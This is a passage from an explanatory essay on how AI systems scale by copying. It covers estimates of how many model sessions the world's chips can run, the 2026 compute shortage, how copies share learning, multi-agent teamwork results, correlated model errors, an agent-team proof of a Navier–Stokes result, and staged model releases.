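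One main server, with a standby ready to replace it, was still enough for 800 million users, so the single writer is weak evidence against the fourth premise. But engineers had to do a lot of work to keep it from limiting ChatGPT, and that work was different from loading more replicas. They rewrote slow queries, including one that combined 12 tables and had caused several serious incidents, and fixed bugs that made programs save the same data twice.

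## How many sessions the world's chips can run

A service that runs out of GPUs needs more of them, and the argument's fifth premise is that enough exist to run very many sessions. Estimates range from about a million sessions to several hundred million. Most rest on the observation that training a large model takes so much hardware that its owner can afterwards run a huge number of sessions on the same machines.

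### Three estimates

Holden Karnofsky arrived at the highest number in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He imagined that an AI system able to do anything a remote worker can do would arrive around 2036. Adapting figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumed it would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computing that went into training would then be enough to run the system for

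10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

or about 300 million years. That is several hundred million copies for a year each, which Karnofsky compared to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He thought the copies could also earn money to rent hardware for more copies.

A writer called devrandom started from a real model in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024). A *compute overhang* exists if there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when somebody works out how to build the first one. Meta trained Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. By devrandom's figures, one H100 can generate about 2,000 tokens a second with such a model, enough for 50 sessions at 40 tokens a second. The cluster could therefore run

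24,000 × 50 = 1.2 million

sessions at once. devrandom assumed that the same ratio would hold for human-level AI.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives a similar number without a calculation in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). His definition of "powerful AI" requires that the hardware used to train it can run millions of instances, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He says the number of instances matches projected cluster sizes for about 2027. To convey the risks, he asks readers to imagine a new country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner.

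These copies and instances are sessions, not replicas. In devrandom's example, if each group of eight GPUs shared one set of weights, the 1.2 million instances would be sessions running on 3,000 replicas, with 400 sessions on each.

### Why the size of the model cancels out

A short calculation shows why training hardware can run so many sessions. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains that a model performs about 2N operations to process one token, where N is the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for that token. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, because the computer must also calculate how to change every weight. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations.

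If training lasted T seconds, the hardware performed 6ND/T operations a second. A session that generates r tokens a second needs 2Nr, so the same hardware can run

(6ND/T) ÷ (2Nr) = 3D/(T × r)

sessions. Llama 3's training data came to about 15 trillion tokens. Suppose training on that much takes 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, and each session generates 10 tokens a second, nearly three times the speed of comfortable speech. The number of sessions is

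3 × 15 trillion ÷ (7.8 million × 10) ≈ 580,000

Model size alone doesn't change how many sessions the training hardware can run. A model ten times as large needs ten times as much hardware to train in the same time, but each session also needs ten times as much. One commenter on devrandom's post made this point and added that developers usually train larger models on more data, so the number of sessions should grow.

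The formula's result is close to devrandom's figure. At 40% of their top speed, 24,000 H100s would take just under eight days to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. If T is eight days and r is 40, the formula gives about 1.6 million sessions. devrandom's figure is lower mainly because 2,000 tokens a second is 28% of what an H100's arithmetic circuits could process with that model.

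Karnofsky's estimate is so much higher because he assumed far more training. At 10 tokens a second, his 10¹⁶ seconds correspond to about 33 quadrillion training tokens, more than 2,000 times Llama 3's 15 trillion. According to a summary of Epoch AI's research, training xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest runs of known size, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 1/2,000 of Karnofsky's 10³⁰. If human-level AI takes much less training than he assumed, it will arrive sooner, but its owner will be able to run fewer sessions on the day training ends.

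devrandom considered how much data a human-level system might need, and estimated that a child takes in about 6 × 10¹⁵ bits over 20 years. Llama 3's training data came to about 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. devrandom called these amounts comparable, but the child's is about 25 times as large, and a model trained on that much data in the same time would leave room for 25 times as many sessions. Most of a child's data is vision, though, and nobody knows how much of it a model would need.

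### Memory, reading and hidden text

The formula counts only arithmetic, but sessions also need memory. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB. Llama 3 70B's weights take up 140 GB at two bytes each, which leaves 500 GB for the KV caches of devrandom's 400 sessions, or 1.25 GB per session. The cache takes about 0.33 MB per token, so the average conversation can't be longer than about 3,800 tokens. That is plenty for most chats, but an agent with 100,000 tokens of context would need a 33 GB cache. Only 15 such agents would fit on a server, and the whole cluster could run 45,000 of them instead of 1.2 million chats.

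Sessions have to process input as well as produce output. Epoch AI modeled Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. By the 2N rule, the rack's top speed of 720 quadrillion operations a second would be enough for about 11 million tokens a second. Epoch AI estimates that the rack would produce 400,000 output tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. It would also have to process 3.2 million input tokens a second for those requests, which accounts for much of the gap. Attention takes additional arithmetic, and the GPUs never reach their top speed. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs and found that the GPUs achieved about 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their advertised memory speed.

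r has to include the tokens a session reads as well as those it writes, except for tokens the engine still has cached. A chat session that reads eight tokens for each one it writes needs about nine times as much arithmetic as the formula gives when r counts only written tokens.

Hidden reasoning also reduces the number of sessions. If nine tenths of a model's output is reasoning that the user never sees, a session that shows 10 tokens a second has to generate 100, so the chips can run 58,000 sessions instead of 580,000.

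*Reinforcement learning* raises the estimate. In this training, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. The attempts take computing that 6ND leaves out. If the attempts double the total computing and training still takes 90 days, the developer must have twice as much hardware, which can run 1.16 million sessions.

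Copies of an AI researcher would also need GPUs for their experiments, which leaves fewer for running the copies. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* raises this objection to the common assumption that a developer would train an AI researcher on a large cluster and then fill the same cluster with millions of instances of it. If half the cluster goes to experiments, half as many researchers can run.

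Together, these corrections could easily reduce the estimate tenfold for a model that reasons at length, and by more for agents with long contexts. The number of sessions would still be well above the number of people on a single company's staff.

### How many workers is a session?

The 580,000 sessions could equal more or fewer than 580,000 workers, depending on how many tokens a second match one person's thinking. Published guesses differ by a factor of 60 or more. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* assumes 100 tokens a minute, and predicts that companies could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes 57.6 million output tokens in a 160-hour month, or 100 tokens a second, and finds that the whole world could support only 6.8 million "AI workers" in early 2026.

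Assumptions about speed alone differ by a factor of 60. Hardware that runs 580,000 sessions at 10 tokens a second is equivalent to about 3.5 million workers if each worker counts as 100 tokens a minute, and to 58,000 if each counts as 100 tokens a second. The lower speed is closer to how fast people write, since even an expert typist produces about 160 tokens a minute. But an agent often generates far more text than a person would to finish the same job, which is a reason to prefer the higher speed.

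Whether a session can do the whole job matters more than how many sessions the chips can run. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that OpenAI had the hardware for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on the narrow set of tasks AI could then do. If an AI system can do nine tenths of an accountant's work, a company still needs accountants for the rest, however many sessions it can run.

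The premise that AI systems scale by copying requires only that the world's chips can run many sessions. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash uses a session for a few seconds, whether or not that session could replace a doctor.

### The chips that exist

Estimates of the world's actual hardware use the *H100-equivalent*, an amount of computing capacity equal to one H100 GPU. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its capacity over several years, as the electrical power of the data centers it rents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts those figures into chips:

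| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million |

The last figure could be anywhere from 1.25 to 2.2 million, because Epoch AI had to guess the mix of chips. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, while its electrical power grew less than tenfold, because newer chips do more computing per watt. ChatGPT's weekly users grew eight- or ninefold over roughly the same period, so OpenAI's computing per user about doubled. But only about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to running its products, and the rest went to research and training.

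Epoch AI's median estimates for the other leading developers at the end of 2025 are 1.6 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. Including OpenAI, the total is about 6 million. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by then, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were already running. Many of the chips outside the leading labs probably ran open models or the recommender systems that choose ads and posts on social media.

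Epoch AI's study of the compute crunch estimates what the newest of these chips could do. It supposes that all 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 GPUs, about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, ran Kimi K2.6 and nothing else, and that each user needed at least 35 tokens a second. Dividing its results by 35 gives the greatest number of sessions that could generate text at the same moment:

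| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

Under the assumptions used earlier for ChatGPT, its 1.2 billion weekly users would have only about half a million replies in progress at an average moment. So the world has far more than enough chips for everyone to chat with a model like Kimi K2.6. The same chips can run only a fortieth as many sessions for agents with very long contexts. This is probably an underestimate, because Epoch AI assumed that the model reads all of its input from scratch for every request, while agents mostly reread text they have already processed.

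A benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis includes this rereading. It replays recorded coding-agent sessions, which average about 27,000 input tokens per request, and adds agents until the system becomes too slow. NVIDIA reports that each GB300 GPU could serve 57.5 agents running DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 30 tokens a second, compared with 1.4 for its older H200. One megawatt was enough for 2,600 agents on the old chips and 61,400 on the new ones, where each agent used about 16 watts, as much as a bright LED bulb.

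The comparison favors the GB300 because NVIDIA, which sells both chips, tuned the GB300's software itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) warns that systems the company set up may have more room for improvement. The power figures cover only the GPUs, not cooling, networking or other processors. Still, at 57.5 agents per chip, the 1.5 million GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could run about 86 million agents. Epoch AI's calculation for requests of 25,000 tokens implies roughly the same number for those chips, even though it used a different model and ignored caching.

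The world's stock of AI computing roughly tripled in 2025. The capacity that manufacturers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Faster memory lets a chip run more agents even if its arithmetic is no faster, and better software can do the same for an old chip.

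### The shortage of 2026

Despite all this hardware, AI companies began to ration access in 2026. In late March, some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude used up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* Anthropic told subscribers that they would reach their limits faster at busy times, and stopped some outside tools from using its flat-rate plans. OpenAI began to close its video generator, Sora, while the number of developers using Codex each week climbed to four million. GitHub temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its coding assistant, according to the podcast SuperDataScience. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30%.

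AI hardware expert Lennart Heim told Scientific American that flat-rate plans fail for AI because someone who uses it ten times as much costs the provider about ten times as much. An office-software company, by contrast, spends little more on a heavy user than on a light one. If ten times as many people each use AI ten times as much, the provider needs close to 100 times the computing. Heim thought companies would rather limit everyone's use than raise prices, at least for a while.

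Use became heavier mainly because of agents. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) analyzes 3.1 quadrillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to models from many companies. It classifies each *API key*, the code that identifies a customer's program to the service, by its pattern of use. Keys with agent-like patterns accounted for 19% of tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026, but only 21% of requests that November. In October, the average agent request carried 86,200 tokens, and the average human request about 3,500. The median gap between requests was 8.5 seconds for agents and 47 seconds for humans.

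Token counts exaggerate how much computing the agents need, because about 99% of their tokens are input and many of those come from a cache. At OpenRouter's average prices, an input token costs an eighth as much if it is cached. A typical agent request would therefore cost about a sixth as much with all its input cached as with none cached. Between early January and late November, paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 52-fold but spending grew only 8.4-fold. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, so agents probably make up a smaller share of AI use elsewhere.

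Epoch AI estimated total demand in May 2026 from several rough indicators. Google processed about 1.2 billion tokens a second, including input, and one estimate for all providers was 5 billion. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per employee per day. That is about the same as one session running day and night at 10 tokens a second. If all the world's software engineers who use AI daily did the same, they would need about 200 million output tokens a second. If each of them spent $300 a day on a cheap model, the most Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers to spend, they would need 4 billion. Few employers would pay that much for every engineer, so the 4 billion figure is better read as possible future demand.

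Demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year and the supply from a given model about 3.4-fold, so the ratio of demand to supply nearly triples each year. At 25,000 tokens per request, the newest chips could supply 6 billion output tokens a second. If both trends continued, demand would exceed supply in less than five months using the high estimate of demand, or in about three years using the low one. At 128,000 tokens per request, the high estimate is already eight times the supply.

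In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Benedict Evans considers the shortage temporary. He says that a single use, software development, caused the shortage in the first half of 2026, and that companies are about to spend a trillion dollars or more on data centers. Models are also becoming more efficient. Evans may be right about the first half of the year, but other jobs that involve long documents and many steps could create similar demand.

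AI can become cheaper even while chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarizes a report that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and the average price per token on OpenRouter fell by 84% in 2026. The price of an hour on a GPU has risen, but each hour produces many more tokens, and customers have switched to cheaper models. A shortage is therefore likely to affect people unequally. Epoch AI expects the largest models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones, which would improve fast enough that they may not notice a decline.

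### From training people to building data centers

In Romer's terms, the weights are non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, but the chips are rival. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have to compete for the same data centers, and within each company, researchers compete with customers for chips.

Copying therefore moves the limit on skilled work from training people to building data centers, which depends on factories and power stations. Heim told Scientific American that software companies had been used to growing 10 or 100 times larger at short notice, but that if AI had 100 times as many users tomorrow, "we just wouldn't have enough compute to serve them." Only a handful of companies can make advanced chips and memory. Heim said the largest chipmaker, TSMC, would go bankrupt if it built factories that then stood partly empty, so it won't expand a hundredfold just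 because one customer asks. Gas turbine makers, which had seen little growth for a decade, are just as cautious about expanding.

Power and money are limits too. One of the largest data centers, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's research summary. It cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 for each H100-equivalent, and can draw 1.1 gigawatts. AI as a whole draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Spending on chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, they could keep quadrupling their computing power each year only if that spending more than doubled each year. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI sped up economic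 growth dramatically.

Even so, hardware grows much faster than the supply of skilled people:

| What grows | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| World population | under 1% |
| Surgeons, if each trains one more every five years | 15% |
| AI computing sold each quarter, since 2024 | 150% |
| World stock of AI computing, in 2025 | about 200% |
| Tokens that the world's chips can produce with a given model | 240% |
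| Demand for tokens | about 900% |

Some estimates of the growth in AI labor are higher still because they also count efficiency gains. Forethought's *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* puts it at more than twentyfold a year. *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research* gets 25-fold by multiplying 2.5 times as much hardware by a tenfold fall in the cost of running a model of a given ability. Counting efficiency this way fairly measures the growth in how many sessions of last year's quality the world could run. It overstates the growth in sessions of the newest models, which tend to be larger or reason for longer, offsetting the savings.

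Better software for running models is a file, like the weights, so an operator can install it on every compatible GPU it already has. An operator can therefore add some sessions as easily as it copies a model, but adding the rest requires new chips, and data centers have to be built and connected to power to run them.

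## Whether copies can pool what they learn and work as a team

The argument's sixth premise is that all these sessions can learn from each other and share out large jobs, which would make them more useful. Copies pool what they learn extremely well while a model is in training, but much less well once it is in use. Teamwork helps a great deal on some tasks but seriously hurts performance on others.

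### Averaging the changes

The best-known argument about shared learning comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he compares digital and analog computing. Digital computers need a lot of energy and precise manufacturing, but any suitable machine can run exactly the same model, so the model can outlast the hardware. An analog machine could use far less power by exploiting the quirks of its own components, but what it learned would work only on that machine and would be lost when it failed. Hinton calls this *mortal* computation and thinks brains work this way.

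A mortal machine can pass on its knowledge only by getting a younger machine to imitate its outputs. Hinton compares this to education, which he calls "a slow and painful process." Digital copies can exchange changes to their weights instead, and developers already rely on this in *data-parallel training*:

1. Every replica starts with the same weights and gets a different batch of text.
2. Each replica calculates a *gradient*, a list showing how to adjust every weight to reduce the errors on its own batch.
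3. The replicas average their gradients.
4. They all make the same change, so their weights are still identical.

With K replicas, the new weights are

w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)/K

where w is the old weights, g₁ to g_K are the gradients, and η sets the size of the step. If four replicas call for changes of +0.3, +0.1, +0.1 and −0.1 to one weight, all four add 0.1. Hinton called this "very democratic" in an interview that CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one replica had read all the batches before changing anything. A thousand replicas can therefore get through as much text in a day as one could in almost three years.

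Only copies can pool what they learn by averaging their weights. Two models trained separately may store the same facts in different places, so averaging their weights usually produces a model that works poorly. Brains have the same problem. Hinton says that knowing all the connection strengths in someone else's brain wouldn't help him, because his own neurons work slightly differently.

How big is the advantage over talking? In an interview that The Singju Post transcribed, Hinton said that digital copies are "billions of times better than us at sharing information." The summary of his 2025 lecture on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page says millions. A trillion weights at 16 bits each make an update of 16 trillion bits, while an hour's lecture at 39 bits per second conveys about 140,000. By that count, one update is worth

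16 trillion ÷ 140,400 ≈ 114 million hours of lectures

This greatly exaggerates the difference. Since the replicas have the same weights and software, any of them could compute another's gradient from the text that produced it, so the gradient can't contain more information about the world than the text does. If the replicas together read four million tokens at each step, that is three million words, which a lecturer could read aloud in about 310 hours.

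Still, 310 hours is a lot to take in during a step that may last less than a minute. The replicas also receive the finished change to their weights, whereas each student at a lecture has to work out what to learn from it.

### What happens after training

The sessions that serve the public don't share weight changes, because the weights of deployed models normally stay fixed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from early 2026, points out that praising a chatbot's answer doesn't change its weights during the chat. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, its software is looking up notes stored in a separate database. Even if a million sessions each discovered the same bug in a program, the next session would have to discover it again.

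Developers have good reasons not to let every session change the weights. Training a network on something new tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Users could also teach the model to be racist, or damage it by accident. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that safety tests may no longer be valid if the model keeps changing after them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* makes the same point with an imaginary coding assistant, whose developers test a fixed version that people then use for months.

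Letting copies learn separately would also be expensive, because users whose models had different weights couldn't share a GPU as efficiently. A technique called *LoRA* partly avoids the problem by leaving the main weights alone and adding a small set of trainable ones. Each set needs only as much memory as a short iPhone video, according to Transformer, but it can't hold a large change in skills.

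Researchers are trying to build models that can keep learning. Google's Titans design adds a small memory module that changes its weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays fixed. Google's Nested Learning design has some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was "not a breakthrough" and probably just made the model forget a little less. The test model had at most 1.3 billion parameters. *Self-Adapting Language Models* describes a model that writes its own training examples and then learns from them.

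Training a model to recite a fact is also easier than training it to use the fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training models on invented facts, followed by 20 to 100 others. Models that had seen only a bare statement of a fact could recite it much better than they could use it. Training on varied restatements cut the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4.

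Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, but late that year experts still disagreed about how close it was. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable." He has a stake in being right, since he cofounded a company to build agents that learn continuously. *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) calls continual learning "a key challenge" for the software around current agents.

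For now, copies mostly share what they learn by writing it down. A note can reach every other session as fast as any file, but how much it helps depends on what it contains. *AhaBench* (2026) tested this with leading models whose weights stayed fixed. In one part, a model tried a problem and then received either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation and code. Every model scored 32 to 90 points higher when it received the explanation and code. In another part, models solved a series of mysteries by questioning a partner who knew the solution. Records of six earlier mysteries helped some models, most clearly Qwen 3.6 Plus, which gained about 13 points. But hints helped more than experience did, and every model lost much of its gain when the hints stopped.

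A session can benefit from another's experience if somebody turns that experience into a good lesson. Developers can also train the next model on records of earlier sessions, which spreads the lesson to every copy, but only when the new model comes out. Neither method resembles the constant averaging that Hinton describes.

### Copying the best employee

Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* assumes that companies will overcome these problems. Patel asks what Google could do with a million AI software engineers as good as Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two of its most celebrated engineers. Each copy would have the original's judgment and tacit knowledge. The company could afford to give its AI workers several PhDs' worth of expertise because it would pay for the training once and use it thousands of times.

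Companies could also copy whole teams. If people could be copied like files, Patel writes, the early staff of SpaceX could work on a thousand projects at once. In another of his examples, copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers and review every change to its software. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialized copies and absorb what they learned through written summaries or direct edits to its weights. Patel expects that there would be almost no miscommunication.

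A firm like this could also copy itself. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that companies consist of people, and nobody can copy people.

Patel sees some limits. A firm that plans everything internally still needs profits and losses to judge whether its plans are any good. Shareholders would find it harder to supervise a chief executive who knew everything that happened in the company. In a footnote, Patel suggests that the copies might do better to communicate in a limited number of tokens, because being brief would force them to work out what matters. This is in some tension with the idea of perfect communication, since a summary always leaves something out.

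Once a skilled AI worker exists, copying it is straightforward, but merging what the copies learn requires solving open problems in continual learning. Researchers can already test whether copies work well as a team.

### When a team beats one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for 260 combinations in all. Every combination had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so each member of a team could use less computing than an agent working alone.

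The teams came in four forms. In *independent* teams, the agents never communicated, and the system joined their answers. *Centralized* teams had a coordinator that handed out the work and checked it. In *decentralized* teams, all the agents debated each other, and *hybrid* teams had both a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents.

| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with the best form of team | Change with the worst |
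|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The best teams on financial tasks raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. The average relative change across all teams and tasks was −0.3%, or practically nothing.

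The financial tasks divided well among agents. One could read news about regulation, another could go through company filings, and a third could look at operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent built a wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages between agents used up the budget.

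Teams without a coordinator can also let mistakes through. On a measure of the extra work that errors cause, where a single agent scores 1, independent teams scored 17.2 and centralized teams 4.4. But the teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

The researchers also found that teams tended to do worse than one agent if that agent could already complete more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is a rough guide, because their statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in performance. On the office tasks, a single agent succeeded 63% of the time, and the best teams still did slightly better.

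The fixed budget matters more for the sixth premise, because the experiment only tests whether four agents make better use of the same computing power than one. Someone with a thousand idle GPUs wants to know whether a thousand agents can get more done than one agent, even if each is less efficient.

Larger teams have their own inefficiencies. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents built web applications in teams of different sizes. The tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose as coordination took up more of the work. Brooks saw much the same pattern in teams of programmers. Token counts don't measure how good the applications were, however.

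### The part nobody can share

Even perfect teamwork has a ceiling, which follows from Amdahl's law. Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, and five of those hours consist of steps that have to happen one after another. Any number of agents can share the other 95. With n agents, the job takes

5 + 95/n hours

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, and five of those hours are work that can't be divided. Ten agents need 14.5 hours and a hundred need just under six. Ten thousand need five hours and 34 seconds, so the extra 9,900 agents save less than an hour. No number of agents can do the job more than 20 times as fast as one agent, because it always takes at least five hours (100 ÷ 5 = 20).

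This assumes that coordination is free. If a coordinator has to spend 36 seconds, or 0.01 hours, on each agent's report, the total becomes

5 + 95/n + 0.01n hours

Now the best team has about 100 agents and takes seven hours. A thousand agents take 15 hours, and ten thousand take 105, which is longer than one agent would take alone. Several coordinators could read reports at the same time, but somebody would then have to combine their conclusions.

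Amdahl's law is less of an obstacle when a job needs only one success. If an attempt to solve a puzzle has a 1-in-1,000 chance of working, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one solution. The agents don't have to share any steps, but they do have to try different things, because a thousand copies pursuing the same bad idea have hardly any more chance of success than one.

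### A thousand copies, two opinions

Groups of people often make better judgments than individuals because their errors partly cancel out. If 11 people each have a 70% chance of being right and err independently, a majority of them will be right 92% of the time. If all 11 always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

Statisticians have a formula for cases in between. When n estimates have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

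n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth two.

Even different models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

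Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer attracts people too. The researchers compared the models with random guessing, not with human test-takers. But they cite a study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do.

Copies of one model should have even more in common, because they share every gap in its knowledge. Random sampling makes their answers vary, but it can't supply a fact missing from the weights. Operators can get more variety by giving the copies different instructions or documents, or by mixing models from several companies, though the 60% figure suggests mixing has limits.

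Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms used randomly chosen models to rank the same applicants, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of the applicants got no interviews. If the firms' rankings had been independent and random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have got none. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, so not all of the difference is error. But an applicant whom one model undervalued couldn't count on the other 19 firms' rankings being independent of that mistake.

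Shared errors are a particular problem when one copy checks another's work. The researchers had models grade each other and found that the graders gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves. If the grader would have given the same wrong answer, it marks that answer as correct. A team of copies therefore needs a check that doesn't depend on the model's own answers.

### Ten thousand agents and a proof

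Mathematicians have such a check in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof. In September 2026, OpenAI used it to confirm the most impressive result so far from a large team of AI agents. The agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. In the equations, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. This was one of the six Millennium Prize Problems still unsolved, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

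OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company divided its agents into groups whose members could communicate with each other, and told some to look for a proof that fluids always behave smoothly and others for a proof that they don't. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, the unforced Euler equations, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems and gave them the Euler solution. Partway through, it used its programming tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once, and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started. Writing it in a form that Lean could check took another 17 hours.

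The agents used about 130 billion output tokens and sent 2.7 million messages. If 10,000 of them worked the whole time, each wrote

130 billion ÷ 10,000 ÷ 316,800 s ≈ 41 tokens a second

and sent about three messages an hour. That is one message for every 48,000 tokens, so the agents spent most of their time working alone. Ten thousand agents make 50 million pairs, and most of those pairs can never have exchanged a message. The team avoided much of the cost of coordination by communicating rarely and letting Codex summarize.

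OpenAI also switched the agents to a newer version of the model with more training during the project, which nobody can do with a human team. But the groups shared ideas as text, so the agents still didn't pool what they had learned by averaging weights.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars." Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

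The result shows that thousands of agents can work on one problem without getting in each other's way. It is unclear how many were needed, because OpenAI hasn't reported the same attempt with 100 or 1,000 agents. The team's share of the credit is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about his progress with Levent Alpöge and adopted their method. OpenAI denies having seen their work, though Scientific American reports that the company's Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method.

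This kind of problem also suits a team of copies unusually well. The agents could try many approaches separately, and because one correct proof was enough, thousands of failed attempts used up only computing time. Lean would reject a false proof even if every agent had judged it correct. Software tests can do a similar job in programming, although they catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for. But no program can check advice about a difficult boss, and if a thousand more copies are asked, they may all make the same mistake.

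## When one change reaches every user at once

The six premises imply that an AI system's influence can spread faster and further than any person's. The speed difference is greatest once people already use a system. ChatGPT took almost four years to reach 1.2 billion weekly users, but OpenAI can change how it answers all of them in a day or two.

### How a new version goes out

Software companies usually begin a release with a *canary*, which Google's *Canarying Releases* defines as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change and its evaluation. For an AI model, the operator loads the new weights onto a few replicas and sends those replicas a small share of the traffic. If the results look good, the operator moves the rest of the traffic over. It keeps the old weights so it can *roll back*, or return to the previous version.

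A small trial catches common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If a fault affects a fraction p of users, the chance that at least one of n testers runs into it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 10,000 testers, a fault that affects one user in a thousand is almost certain to appear, but one that affects one in a million has only a 1% chance. After a full release to 500 million people, the rarer fault would affect about 500 of them.

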